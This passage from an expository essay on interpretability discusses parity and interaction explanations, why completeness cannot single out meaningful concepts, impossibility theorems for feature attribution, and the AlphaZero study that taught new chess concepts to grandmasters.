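Parity is the opposite case. Suppose a network's output is 1 if an odd number of variables are present and 0 otherwise, as in the coin-flip example. People can state this rule in one word, but it needs as many interactions as possible. In Harsanyi's formula for a set of $s$ variables, only subsets of odd size contribute, they all have the same sign, and there are $2^{s-1}$ of them, so

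$$I(S) = (-1)^{s+1}\, 2^{s-1}.$$

With four variables, all 15 non-empty sets have an effect:

| Variables in the set | Number of sets | Effect of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | −2 | −12 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 1 | −8 | −8 |

The totals add up to 0, the correct output for four variables. The effects of the largest sets are the strongest but also the hardest to understand.

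With ten variables there are 1,023 effects, and the largest in magnitude is −512. A threshold of 5% of the largest effect removes all sets of up to five variables and leaves 386 salient interactions. The explanation then predicts 0 for every masked version that leaves five or fewer variables present, which is wrong when one, three or five are present. OR interactions help if there are only two variables, because "exactly one of them" is the OR minus the AND, but the explanation still needs two interactions for what people would call a single idea.

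To test this exception to their sparsity proof, Ren and colleagues trained a small network on 1,000 random ten-digit sequences of zeros and ones to detect whether the number of ones was odd, and it got all 1,000 right. They then measured $p$, the exponent that describes how quickly the average output falls as more variables are masked. It was between 9.9 and 19.7, compared with about 0.9 to 1.5 for language models. When half of the visible variables are masked, the proof's condition guarantees that about 35% of the average output remains if $p$ is 1.5, but only about a thousandth if $p$ is 9.9, which is too little for the proof to guarantee a short list.

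Ren and colleagues write that parity isn't typical of classification because it has no "inference patterns". This is true if a pattern must be a set of variables that push the output in one direction. But "odd" is a pattern that is meaningful to people, and ordinary language has something similar, where a second "not" can cancel the first.

A description that is short in interactions may therefore not be short in words, and vice versa. The network that recognises the sky from any blue patch also has a rule that takes few words but many ANDs. The motorbike set of light, front wheel and middle frame is a single interaction, but it has no name. If an explanation needs hundreds of interactions, the network may be hard to understand, or its rule may be simple but long when written as a sum of ANDs.

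Researchers could shorten some lists by adding more building blocks, such as "odd" or "most of", just as ORs shortened the list for the sky. But ORs also made the explanation ambiguous, and every further building block would make it more ambiguous.

### Why completeness cannot select meaning

Even if a complete set of nameable concepts exists, a search for completeness can easily return a different set. Let $M$ be any transformation of the concept values that we can undo. If a rule $g$ recovers the output from the original values, then undoing $M$ and applying $g$ recovers it from the transformed values:

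$$g\big(M^{-1}(M(c(x)))\big) = g(c(x)).$$

The completeness score allows any rule, so the original and transformed concepts always have the same score, as with the sum and difference of "bed" and "pillow".

There are far more unnatural sets than natural ones. Bed, pillow and window distinguish eight kinds of picture. If we treat a concept and its opposite as the same, the number of sets of three yes-or-no concepts that also distinguish all eight is

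$$\frac{8!}{3! \cdot 2^3} = 840.$$

All 840 sets of concepts are equally complete, whatever the network does with the eight kinds of picture. One set consists of bed, pillow and window. Another might contain a concept that is present if the picture shows none of these three things, only a bed, only a pillow, or all three. With four original concepts instead of three, there are more than 54 billion sets.

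Requiring a simple rule reduces the number of concept sets but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a logit is twice the value of "bed" plus the value of "pillow". For a picture with values of 3 and 1, the logit is 7. The same logit can be computed from the sum of the two values, which is 4, and their difference, which is 2. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, these give 6 + 1 = 7. The two explanations give the same logit for every picture, so both satisfy the definition of complete faithfulness that Kumar and Ahuja use, which requires the surrogate to reproduce the output on every possible input.

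In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a related theorem about programs that look for the independent factors behind unlabelled data, such as the shape and colour of objects. For any set of independent factors, infinitely many transformations mix all of them together and still produce exactly the same distribution of data. In the simplest case, two independent factors follow the same bell curve. A plot of one against the other is a round cloud of points. The cloud looks the same after a turn of 45 degrees, but each new axis mixes both factors. The cloud does not show which axes were the original ones, so a program can find them only with further assumptions about the data or the program's design.

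The theorem is about factors in data and doesn't involve a network's output or the names people give concepts, but concept explanations face much the same difficulty. Concept-discovery methods try to overcome it with thresholds and extra terms that favour some mixtures over others. Yeh and colleagues' method sets low similarities to zero, FACE allows only non-negative values, and sparse autoencoders keep the number of active features small.

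Such preferences can favour the concepts that people would name, but this depends on the data. Suppose that "bed" and "pillow" each have a value of 1 when present, and that a method minimises the sum of the absolute values. The method could use "bed" and "pillow" themselves, or their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$ to keep the concept vectors the same length.

| Present in the picture | Total with "bed" and "pillow" | Total with sum and difference |
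|---|---|---|
| only one of them | 1 | 1.41 |
| both | 2 | 1.41 |

If beds and pillows usually appear separately, the method returns the two concepts that have names. But if both appear in more than about 41% of the pictures that show either, it returns the mixtures instead. Its choice depends on how often things occur together, whereas people have separate words for beds and pillows even though they usually see them together.

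Training also removes some of this freedom. Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's activations and found that the trained network's own units matched human concepts much better than arbitrary mixtures of units did. Completeness can't explain the difference, because the rotation left the network's output unchanged.

### Theorems about input features

Several impossibility theorems cover related problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods such as SHAP, which give each input feature one number. It calls a method complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the output for an input and the average output for a set of baseline inputs. Completeness in this sense doesn't require that anyone could work out the network's output on other inputs from the numbers.

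Suppose a network scores loan applicants on income alone, and gives one applicant 0.6 and baseline applicants an average of 0.4. A complete method then has to give income an attribution of +0.2. The attribution would be the same whether a slight increase in this applicant's income raised or lowered the score, so it doesn't tell the applicant whether earning more would help.

The main theorem extends this to networks with many features, for methods that also satisfy linearity. If the features act independently of each other, a linear method has to give each feature the attribution it would get on its own. For any behaviour near an input and any attribution, some model therefore has both, because its outputs far from the input can be chosen to produce that attribution. If someone judges from the attribution alone whether a model's output is rising or falling, then in the worst case their success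 rates on rising models and on falling models add up to at most 100%, which guessing also achieves.

The theorem requires a model class flexible enough to include certain piecewise linear functions, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size meet. Bilodeau and colleagues note that no general impossibility result could hold without such a condition, since most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. They also tested the theorem's prediction on networks trained in the usual way, using eight tabular and image datasets. SHAP performed close to chance at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output. The researchers recommend running the network many times on changed inputs to answer such questions directly.

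These results don't show whether the trade-off is unavoidable for concepts. They apply to methods that reduce a network's behaviour to one number per feature, while ten variables have up to 1,023 AND interactions. A set of concepts that passes the same-values test loses no information about the output on the inputs tested. The theorem also doesn't cover whether explanations are meaningful to people. But part of the argument also applies to interaction concepts. Their effects depend only on the outputs for masked samples, so two networks can have identical effects even if one network's output rises and the other's falls as a half-hidden pillow comes into view.

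*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if the features are strongly correlated. Suppose two features carry almost the same information, and one trained model relies more on the first while an equally good one relies more on the second. A ranking that follows each model is unstable because it changes from one model to the other. A fixed ranking is wrong about one of the models, and a tie is incomplete because it leaves the two features unranked. This conflict comes from comparing several models, so the proof doesn't rule out a faithful explanation of one network. It also doesn't involve names for concepts.

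Small differences in how demands are worded can determine whether they contradict each other. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024), which covers methods that build explanations from a sample of data, proves that five sets of requirements are contradictory and five others are compatible. A theorem about whether concept explanations can be faithful, complete and meaningful to people at once would need a mathematical definition of "meaningful to people", which is still missing.

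Positive guarantees also exist, but only relative to the concept values a method is given. In *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), one program selects a few concepts that should let a classifier recognise the correct class, while another looks for concepts that mislead it. If the first usually succeeds and the second can at most make the classifier abstain, then under some further conditions the selected concepts carry nearly all the information about the class. The guarantee can hold even when a concept's name is misleading, for example when a value called "wings" encodes the species of a bird.

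Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to keep using counterexamples to prove methods unfaithful, because they expect every method to fail an all-or-nothing standard. The same-values test supports this expectation, since a single pair of inputs is enough to fail it. For most purposes, knowing how large the error is and how often it occurs is more useful.

### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

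It is also possible to add concepts to a vocabulary. Adding "window" removes the clash between the two bedrooms, and people may be able to learn concepts they don't yet have a word for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with weaker ones from the same search and looked for a concept vector $v$ that could explain the choice:

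$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every step } t,$$

where $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred and the weaker continuation. The concept thus has to be at least as strong at every step of the preferred play. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum of the absolute entries favours vectors that involve few activations.

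The researchers then tested whether a concept could help another player. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions of the same kind. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also required activations from AlphaZero's games to reconstruct the concept better than activations from human games did, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. At these rates, 17 or 18 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

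Four grandmasters took part, three of them with ratings between 2700 and 2800, which puts them among the best players in the world. They first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move. The numbers of puzzles in this table follow from the published percentages:

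| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. This tests part of human meaningfulness directly, because they had to predict what AlphaZero would do, whereas players in the Go study by Zhou and colleagues only interpreted patterns. The grandmasters' comments also suggest that some of the ideas were new to them. One called a pawn advance in front of White's own king "not natural".

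The numbers are small, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. All four went through the same three phases, so we can't tell how much they would have improved without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, or whether the second set of puzzles was easier. They may also have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of particular concepts. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they checked for this by training it on random positions for comparison, and it improved much less, but they didn't do this with the grandmasters.

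Some concepts were also harder to learn than others. For one concept, a grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four moves at first and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe this concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. Another concept involved giving up material for space. One player found the right move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards, apparently because they expected the opponent to keep the extra material.

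Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge may go beyond what people know but is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". Their results support this only for the few concepts that passed the filters, and only for some of the world's best players. Even another version of AlphaZero failed to learn most of the candidate concepts. Some of these may have been artifacts of a single position, which an explanation can leave out. But if AlphaZero's play depends on the others, people might have to learn them too for an explanation to be complete.
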